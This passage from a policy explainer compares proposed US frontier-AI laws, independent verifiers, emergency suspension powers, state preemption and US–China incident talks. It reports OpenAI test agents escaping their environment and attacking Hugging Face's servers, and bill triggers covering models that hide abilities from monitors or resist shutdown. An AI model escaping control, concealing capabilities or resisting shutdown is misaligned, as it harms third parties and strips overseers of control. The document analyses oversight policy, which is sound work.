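A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The audit closely resembles Illinois's, including the ban on financial ties and the duty to publish a summary.

Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks, monitoring and precautions were adequate. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. This would prevent the company from softening or delaying bad news before the government saw it, a protection the White House Accord lacks.

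If a report recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do in response. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The text does not directly require the company to adopt the recommendations, but the under secretary's regulations would have to cover when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

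The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model was likely to bring benefits worth $200 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $100 billion, so a verifier who simply compared the two totals would pass the model. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, especially if the benefits went mainly to others. The estimates would also be open to dispute, because nobody can yet measure the benefits or the risk reliably.

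The company would choose and pay its verifier, much as companies do with financial auditors. To limit the pressure this puts on verifiers, the bill would require the under secretary to confirm a verifier's independence from the AI industry before granting a license, and to revoke the license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its license if it had warned the company of the problem and been ignored, which gives verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing. But the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits after a catastrophe, removing one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

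Verification might start slowly. The duty would begin a year after the under secretary licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. The few groups that can assess frontier models, such as METR, have small staffs and close ties to the industry. If none qualified, very large developers would have no verifier. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report on the market for verifiers every year.

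### Could the government stop a model?

The most important addition to the June draft would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This emergency power would cover models still in training and models that a company never planned to sell.

The Secretary could act quickly by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. Once the order was issued, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days of being served unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last another 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order repeatedly,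 with a new finding each time.

Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of work or sales because of an official's mistake. That is a serious loss, but an emergency order that had to wait for a lawsuit might come too late to stop agents that can break into a network in hours.

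The limited evidence required for an order is a bigger weakness. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department had already published methods for making one. Otherwise, the Secretary could suspend a model with only a written explanation. The bill also defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending", so a lawyer could argue that any foreseeable catastrophic risk already present in a model counts as imminent.

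Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models that had learned substantially from it. An order would be of little use once a company had published the model's weights, because it would not bind people who had downloaded the model and were acting on their own.

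The procedure would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's models without a public finding or a hearing. The bill might not have prevented that, since officials could have said they were keeping sensitive technology from foreigners. A court would then have had to decide whether fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of their reason.

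### The kill switch bill

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which responded more directly to the July attack. Lieu co-chairs the Democratic commission that had opposed the June draft.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The response would depend on the severity of the incident. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records needed to investigate them.

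The Next Web reported that the bill would cover firms earning at least $500 million a year from AI and models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power. The government could step in if a model pursued a goal its developers had not intended, hid an ability from its monitors or resisted being shut down. It could also act after a model killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. Both thresholds are far below the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties and $1 billion. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

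Several of these triggers describe what happened in July, since OpenAI never intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. But the bill exempts adversarial tests in controlled conditions. OpenAI could have claimed the exemption because the agents were taking a test, but the government could have argued that the conditions were no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet.

A shutdown switch would not have solved the main problem in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not know that it needed to. The duties to report and preserve records might have helped more. The switch requirement would also be hard to meet for open-weight models.

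The sponsors cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll did not mention the effect on open-weight models, which made the idea easier to support. The bill had not become law by early December.

### Monitoring self-improvement

In August, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, H.R. 10180. Whitesides presented it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company staff. In his office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, he warned that Washington was "flying blind" on how fast companies were handing AI research over to AI systems.

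The bill would add two conditions to future agreements under which the government tests frontier models before release. The developer would have to disclose, on request, how much AI systems had helped build the model, including an estimate of how much of that work no human had reviewed. The government would also have to test whether the model could do AI research by itself. Officials would need this information first if they ever wanted to control the pace of development.

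The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) places no duty on a developer that declines to sign an agreement. A company that considered its research methods too sensitive to share could refuse, and the government would lose the other tests as well. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on the same subject show how closely companies guard this information. CAISI already had agreements with five developers in June, and the bill's conditions would apply only to new agreements. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as introduced, with no later stage.

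### The Senate's September draft

In the Senate, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota, who largely decides which bills reach a vote. Theirs was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over the dangers of AI had made the talks more urgent.

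The negotiators did not publish a text, so the public knew its contents only from congressional aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that the negotiators were discussing making companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for federal courts. Days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

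A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. A shopkeeper who knows the floor is wet, for example, has to dry it or put up a sign. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce ask a developer to prove that it was taking such steps.

A duty of care would be stricter than a duty to publish a plan and follow it. For example, OpenAI let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alert. Under a disclosure law, the main question would be whether that broke the company's own framework. A duty of care would let the government ask whether a careful developer would have stopped the test, whatever the framework said. But nobody yet agrees on what a careful AI developer does, and until regulators or courts settled that, companies would have trouble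 knowing whether they were complying.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far to go. Cruz described the aim as addressing catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, which is narrower than a general duty to make AI safe and would not obviously cover agents that hack other companies. Outside the talks, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna called for government certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies.

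OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned, with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". But on September 29, the day six companies signed the White House Accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled. It was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Meanwhile, states continued to work on their own rules (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

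### Which state laws would survive?

The June draft would have let only the federal government regulate how AI models are developed. States could still have regulated the models' release and use, and their general laws would still have applied. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that states could no longer have required companies to test models before release.

That line is hard to draw for laws like California's SB 53, whose frameworks cover training, internal use and release together. A state rule requiring a report would probably have been void if an agent broke out during training, but the state could still have required a report if a customer's agent broke out after release. Most of the summer's incidents happened before release, when states would have had the least power.

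The FRONTIER Act instead divides power by subject. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still apply general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Act's preemption clause, unlike the June draft's, has no expiry date.

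According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" makes it uncertain whether the clause would override them. It could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case all three laws might survive. It could also mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, so that a state could keep rules that matched them. A court would start from the text of the law, and a sponsor's summary might not persuade it to ignore the word "new". Companies could spend years litigating which rules applied, although a uniform law is supposed to give them certainty.

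The clause also leaves a gap because it protects developers of any AI model from new state rules on these subjects, while the federal duties apply only to those that have crossed 10^26 operations. A state could not require the maker of a smaller but dangerous model to report an incident, and federal law would not require it either. This gap would probably include distilled models, which New York abandoned a plan to cover.

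In other ways the clause is narrow. It does not mention duties to make a model safe, so a state could apparently still require a shutdown switch, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, and they would matter more under the FRONTIER Act because the bill has none of its own. Employees could use the bill's public channel to report an incident confidentially, but the bill would not stop an employer who found out from firing them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized both the lack of whistleblower protections and the preemption of state safeguards.

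### Is one national rule worth the price?

The usual argument for preemption is that fifty different sets of rules would waste effort without making anyone safer. A company might have to report the same incident in fifty formats with fifty deadlines, which would be a greater burden for a small developer than for Google. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised it for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards.

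In 2026 that was mainly a worry about the future. Only three states had passed such laws, with very similar texts. A developer could meet most of the requirements by following the strictest version of each rule, for example by reporting incidents within 72 hours everywhere. Compliance costs could rise quickly if other states chose different definitions, but the three existing laws are a weak reason to stop all states from acting.

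OpenAI proposed a compromise in a policy blueprint published on June 3, under which Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states. The company called this approach "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two further proposals in the blueprint: a stronger CAISI that would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement, and a government-wide plan for computing power, cybersecurity and defenses against biological threats.

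Reverse federalism would extend the protections that states had already passed to the whole country, but it would also freeze the rules as they stood in June. The July attack exposed a gap in California's incident rule, and in August OpenAI itself asked the state to extend the law. Under the company's June plan, California could not have made that change, and everyone would have had to wait for Congress.

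States have generally moved faster than Congress. California's law took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it, while Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December. But a federal law could still impose some requirements sooner than the states, or cover more. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act by the end of 2026, its yearly audits would have been due by the end of 2027, just before the audits Illinois requires. Its incident rule would also have closed the gap in California's law.

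Both House texts would keep a role for states in enforcement. A state attorney general could receive the confidential reports and sue a developer, unless the US attorney general was already suing over the same violation. This would help if federal officials enforced the law too weakly, but not if the law itself was out of date.

Preemption is therefore easier to justify when the federal rule is at least as strong as the state rule it replaces and Congress must soon revisit it. The FRONTIER Act meets the first condition for incident reports but has no expiry date. The June draft had one, but its reporting deadline was five times as long as New York's. A better preemption clause would override state law on each subject only once the matching federal duty took effect, protect only developers that the federal law covers, and name the state provisions it overrides.

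## How do the three bills of late 2026 differ?

In early December 2026, members of Congress were promoting three frontier AI bills, all of which would leave stronger state laws in force. The first is a revision of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on several subjects. The second is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. The third is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on December 3 as part of what his news release called a "major AI safety package".

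According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who tests a model and whether its developer has to wait for the result.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
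|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | No federal approval or binding safety standard | Model must meet federal safety standards | Federal approval |
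| How the government can stop a model | Order against a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model | Refusal of approval |
| Rule for internal use | No approval needed | Government tests the model first | Approval applies to release |
| Direct limits on the pace of progress | None | CAISI can require them | None |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

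### Licensing compared with auditing

MONITOR would create a licensing system for advanced AI models. A developer would have to wait for approval before releasing a model, just as a drug company has to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve a new medicine, and a slow review would keep the model off the market. FRONTIER would let developers choose their own release dates unless the government stepped in, which is how most products are already treated. Private verifiers would examine the developers.

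The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If testers could not agree whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the regulator could withhold approval under MONITOR until it had better evidence. Under FRONTIER, officials would have to justify an order against the model, which people might already be using.

Licensing is worth its cost if it prevents more harm than the waiting causes. As an invented example, suppose a review delays each model by a month, which costs users $500 million in lost benefits. One model in 200 would otherwise cause $200 billion in damage, and the review catches half of those. The review then prevents, on average,

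1/200 × 1/2 × $200 billion = $500 million

of damage per model, so it just breaks even. If the review caught four dangerous models in five, it would prevent $800 million, and if it caught one in five, only $200 million. The case for licensing therefore depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the size of the danger.

OpenAI called for licensing in 2023. By June 2026, however, CSIS saw a consensus forming around a lighter approach, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks. Laws in California, New York and Illinois took this approach, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts followed it. MONITOR returns to licensing.

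MONITOR would rely on private organizations to do the testing, so a license would be only as reliable as their reports. The Federal Aviation Administration similarly let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. It approved the plane without fully understanding the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Independent verifiers should be more reliable than a manufacturer's employees, but a regulator that cannot repeat their tests has to take much of their work on trust.

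FRONTIER's weakness is that it sets no binding federal standard, so a verifier has to judge a company's precautions by the company's own plan and the verifier's expertise. Two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same precaution, and a company could look for the more lenient verifier.

### Government evaluators and binding standards

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills.

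The evaluators would have a firmer position than METR's team at Anthropic, which works there at the company's invitation. The closest precedent may be nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American plants, who can watch the work as it happens without having to depend on the operator's reports. An evaluator at OpenAI in June could have seen the alert about ExploitGym and asked why the test was still running. The evaluator might have made the same decision as OpenAI's own staff, who investigated the alert and let the test continue, but would have had no test results to lose by stopping it.

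*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that SAFE would require safety frameworks and incident reports. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said. Maloy said companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

Binding standards would address the problem of lenient verifiers because every company would face the same test, but they can go out of date. A standard set in April 2026 that required a model to fail certain hacking tasks would have been much less informative by December. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a far harder network every time. Jacobs says the bill can adapt as the technology changes, but that would require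 the regulator to revise its standards within months, and federal agencies often take years to write a rule.

### SAFE's limits on the pace of progress

Hashim and colleagues write that SAFE was the first bill to directly address pacing and recursive self-improvement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in August, would task CAISI with tracking how far AI systems do AI research by themselves. SAFE would also let CAISI limit such research.

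Under the draft, CAISI could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The inputs include computing power, which is easier to measure than capabilities. But a limit on computing power alone could fail when it is most needed, because it doesn't restrict gains from better methods. Suppose a company may only double its training computation each year, and better methods triple what it gets out of each operation. Its effective computation then grows 2 × 3 = 6 times a year. If AI researchers speed up the discovery of better methods so that the gain is tenfold, the same limit allows growth of 2 × 10 = 20 times a year.

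A limit on capabilities would cover both sources of growth, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it is partly trained, so a company might break the limit before anyone had measured the model. CAISI would therefore need tests during training, which evaluators working inside the company could run. The rule would also make little difference if companies could set their own limits and CAISI accepted generous ones.

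CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The word "specified" matters because oversight can become a formality. If AI agents propose 1,000 changes to a training program each day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. A company that assigned two people would nominally have human oversight, but most changes would go through unread. A useful rule would have to specify how many changes people must check, or which kinds.

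A legal limit of this sort would also avoid most of the antitrust trouble that a private agreement between developers could cause.

### The 18-month delay

Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, they would start on January 1, 2029. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. The record of 2026 supports them, since GPT-6.2 Astra's results at AISI came less than eight months after Mythos Preview's.

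The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. But until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would have to learn of emergencies from voluntary testing, reports under state laws and employees willing to speak up. Those sources could miss an emergency, since in July even OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

The sponsors have a practical reason for the delay, since the regulator would need to hire staff and write standards, and companies would need time to meet them. But some duties don't depend on new standards. Congress could require companies to report incidents and admit government observers within a few months, and leave the binding tests until later.

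### Liability and penalties

SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials after OpenAI's agents attacked it. Under a rule like SAFE's, Hugging Face could have claimed those costs without showing that OpenAI intended the attack.

Liability gives a company a reason to pay for precautions that mostly protect other people. If a better sandbox costs $5 million and prevents a 10% chance of $100 million in damage to outsiders, it saves those outsiders $10 million on average. But a company that never has to pay for the damage may not buy the sandbox. The incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than its assets and insurance cover. For those, the law has to rely on testing and the power to stop a model.

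SAFE also includes civil penalties. The fines in Trahan's July bill could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from her office, but for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, those fines might still cost less than delaying a new model by a month. The government's power to keep the model off the market would probably influence such a company more than the fines.

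### A hypothetical: using a dangerous model internally

Suppose a hypothetical company, Alder, finishes a model that can break into a hardened computer network within a day. Alder wants to use the model for internal research for six months and then release it. Assume every provision of each bill is in force.

Under FRONTIER, Alder would decide for itself. Its verifier might warn that the research network had an unsafe connection to the internet, like the package server at OpenAI. Alder would have to take the warning seriously, because the government could use it as grounds for an order, but the model could already be in use in the meantime. The July version let the Secretary suspend even internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Alder's lawyers would argue that a model on the company's own computers was not attacking anyone, and officials could answer that OpenAI's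 agents had also been on OpenAI's own computers.

MONITOR would give the government more control, but later. It requires approval only for release, so Alder could use the model internally for six months before applying. By then the riskiest period might be over. Most of the incidents of 2026 involved models in training or testing. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a license for release alone would not have covered it. MONITOR would do more about misuse by customers, because the regulator could examine Alder's safeguards before the public got the model.

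Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before Alder's staff could start using it. If they found the internet connection and the standards prohibited it, Alder would have to close the connection before staff could use the model. CAISI could require people to approve any experiments Alder wanted the model to run by itself. If the model escaped anyway and damaged a hospital's systems, SAFE's liability rule would let the hospital seek compensation from Alder.

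SAFE therefore deals best with this case, but Alder would have to wait longer to learn whether its model is useful. The delay would also affect safety research, since Alder's own safety staff might need to use the model to study it. A sensible standard would let them do so in an isolated environment before the full evaluation.

### How dangerous must a model be?

The legal standard for blocking a model can matter as much as who tests it. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack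 or the model's escape from its developer's controls.

Alder's model would probably pass that test. It could do great damage in the wrong hands, but officials would have trouble showing that a particular disaster of that size was imminent. By the time they could, an order might be too late.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, described the draft as much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its contents sensible policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

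A narrow test protects developers from arbitrary officials. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June, which came without a public finding or hearing, shows why a company might want one. But a law can limit officials in other ways, such as short deadlines and published reasons, and still let them act before a disaster is imminent. Under SAFE, the government could use standards to deal with ordinary risks, and its emergency power would apply when a model posed what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger".

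### Can the government do the testing?

All three bills depend on a federal office being able to judge the most capable AI models, or at least the people who test them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether one can. It describes CAISI as under-resourced and sidelined, and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. The July FRONTIER Act never mentioned CAISI, and it dropped the June draft's funding and its provision for paying technical experts above the normal federal scale.

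Funding would not solve every problem. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's plan for a federal law in June and found that the plan's most important requirements relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. A license or a safety standard would have the same problem, since either needs a test that people can trust.

A shortage of staff could weaken the law. Suppose five developers each finish six models or major updates a year, and a government team can test eight a year. The regulator needs four teams to test all 30. With three, it falls six further behind every year. If the law makes developers wait for the tests, the shortage will delay their releases, and they will press the regulator to shorten its tests. The public bears the risk of the untested models if the law lets developers go ahead without waiting.

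Few private organizations can do the testing instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to do it at first because no independent private market for it exists yet. Approved private assessors could gradually take over, with the government keeping the power to act. This supports SAFE's approach. Britain's AI Security Institute also shows that a government body can test frontier models well, although it needed five months to build the network that the Astra models broke into.

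### Who pays the auditor?

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. This rule would stop a company from paying extra for a favorable report, but the company could still hire a different evaluator the following year. An evaluator that depends on the company for income would therefore still have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

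Congress could break the connection by having the regulator charge each developer a fee and choose the verifier. Developers would still pay, but a verifier that wanted more work would have to satisfy the regulator. This arrangement would suit either FRONTIER or MONITOR. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and its inspectors remain government employees.

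Government evaluators also have conflicts of interest, because they may hope for a job at the company where they are stationed. A waiting period before taking such a job would help, but it would also make the government job less attractive to experts. Moving evaluators between companies every few years would have less of a downside, and it would reduce the problem of close friendships with one company's staff.

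### Small firms and open-weight models

A review costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million, a developer that spends $1 billion on a model pays an extra 2%, while one that spends $50 million pays an extra 40%. Licensing also adds a delay, which a company with several products can survive more easily than a start-up with only one. Schiff himself warned against using regulation to "lock in monopolies" in a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

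Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to companies that can afford them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the July bill covered only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models because it tied the duties to spending on AI development (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Office of Rep. Obernolte). This is a good answer for most start-ups, but a spending threshold would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such a company, but only after the model had been tested.

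Approval before release has its greatest advantage for open-weight models. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so auditing after release gives the public little protection.

The same reasoning makes licensing hard on people who publish weights. They can't promise to add filters or watch for misuse later, so a cautious regulator might refuse almost every capable open model. American researchers and companies would then lose the benefits of openness, while anyone could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro from China. Refusing an American model would still have some value if it was much more capable than the open models already available, but if it was about equal, the refusal would mainly send users to the Chinese one. A regulator could account for this by comparing each model with what people can already download.

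### Could the courts strike down the rules?

A developer could argue that a licensing requirement for AI models violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", meaning rules that require government permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A publisher of model weights could claim the same protection.

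The government would answer that it was regulating what a model can do, such as breaking into a network, not the ideas it expresses. That argument looks stronger for a hosted service than for published weights, and stronger for hacking than for a model's political opinions. Courts haven't settled the question. Lawmakers could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and allow a prompt court ruling. A license with a deadline and fast access to a judge would be easier to defend than one that officials could delay indefinitely.

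Disclosure rules face a smaller risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A report on whether a model can write malware is more factual and less political, so FRONTIER's reports should be safer from this kind of challenge.

The Fifth Amendment separately requires due process, which normally means the government must give a company notice and a chance to be heard before taking away something valuable. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials stop dangerous mining at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The emergency orders in SAFE and FRONTIER could be justified the same way if a hearing followed soon. Americans for Responsible Innovation also calls for a fair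 and clearly defined procedure for restricting a model.

The new bills would keep state laws in force, so the rules in California, New York and Illinois would still apply if a court struck down the federal ones. The July FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, called it "a bold bet" to replace them with a federal version that might not survive review itself.

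### Prospects in the next Congress

None of the bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Schiff introduced MONITOR with a month to go, so he will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, as will Trahan with FRONTIER. SAFE's sponsors had not yet introduced their bill. In November they were asking experts for comments on a discussion draft, in coordination with the committees responsible.

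Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the two bills that have only Democratic sponsors. The majority chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Ted Cruz as its chair. She has her own frontier AI framework, so the new majority may start from that instead of one of the three bills.

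Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and if President Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His June order ruled out using its review process to create mandatory licensing, and he has promised never to stifle AI's growth. MONITOR is therefore the hardest of the three bills for him to accept, even though his officials decided in June which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol.

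Having a Republican sponsor helps SAFE, but it has only one. Trahan says she is still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act with her, though he has not formally joined the new version. Some other Republicans see a political reason to act. Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Hashim and colleagues report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI.

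Preemption is the most obvious thing for the two parties to trade. The administration, much of the industry and free-market groups want one national rule. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute about Cantwell's framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law must override state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Democrats who want government testing may have to give up some state powers to get Republican votes. FRONTIER would be a poor version of that trade, because states would lose the power to set stricter rules without gaining a binding federal safety standard. SAFE would create such a standard, but its 18-month delay would leave a gap unless the sponsors shortened it or kept state laws in force until the federal rules began.

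## Which international agreements are proposed, and who opposes them?

None of the bills before Congress could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in Beijing. US law applies to American companies and foreign ones that do business in the United States, but a developer elsewhere can train a similar model and let anyone download it. For that reason, AI company staff called for an international effort in their July statement, and Dario Amodei's third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

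People use "global governance" of AI to mean at least four things. Governments could warn one another about serious incidents, test models to common standards, agree on limits to what models can do or how fast they improve, or create an international body with powers of its own. Governments give up little by sharing warnings, but an international body with powers would take away some of their control over their own industries. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warnings, while the other three measures were still proposals.

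| Kind of agreement | Current proposal | What states would have to do | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warnings | US–China incident channel | Promptly tell the other side about serious incidents | Both governments |
| Common testing standards | Manchester Compact | Make sure developers disclose risks and independent experts can check them | The UK government |
| Limits on capability or pace | AI 2040: Plan A | Pause training, then open all AI research to one another | A US research group |
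| International body with powers | MIRI's draft treaty | Cap the size of training runs and let a joint body monitor chips | A US research group |

### A warning channel between the United States and China

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former US officials argued that Washington would also learn about China's advances and weaknesses from such talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session had taken place by September 24 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On September 26, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a further dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

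US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the US and Chinese governments to be able to alert each other quickly when one of their own country's models is involved in a serious incident. As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff a channel for these alerts or what would happen after one was sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

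The channel would be most useful if an escaped model's actions looked like an act of war. If agents from an American test broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers, and a quick call from Washington could persuade them that nobody had ordered it. But American officials couldn't make that call until they knew about the escape, so the channel's speed depends on how quickly companies are required to report incidents. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, and no federal law required it to tell the government.

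In a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from warnings to common standards, which is where Britain wants to start.

### The Manchester Compact

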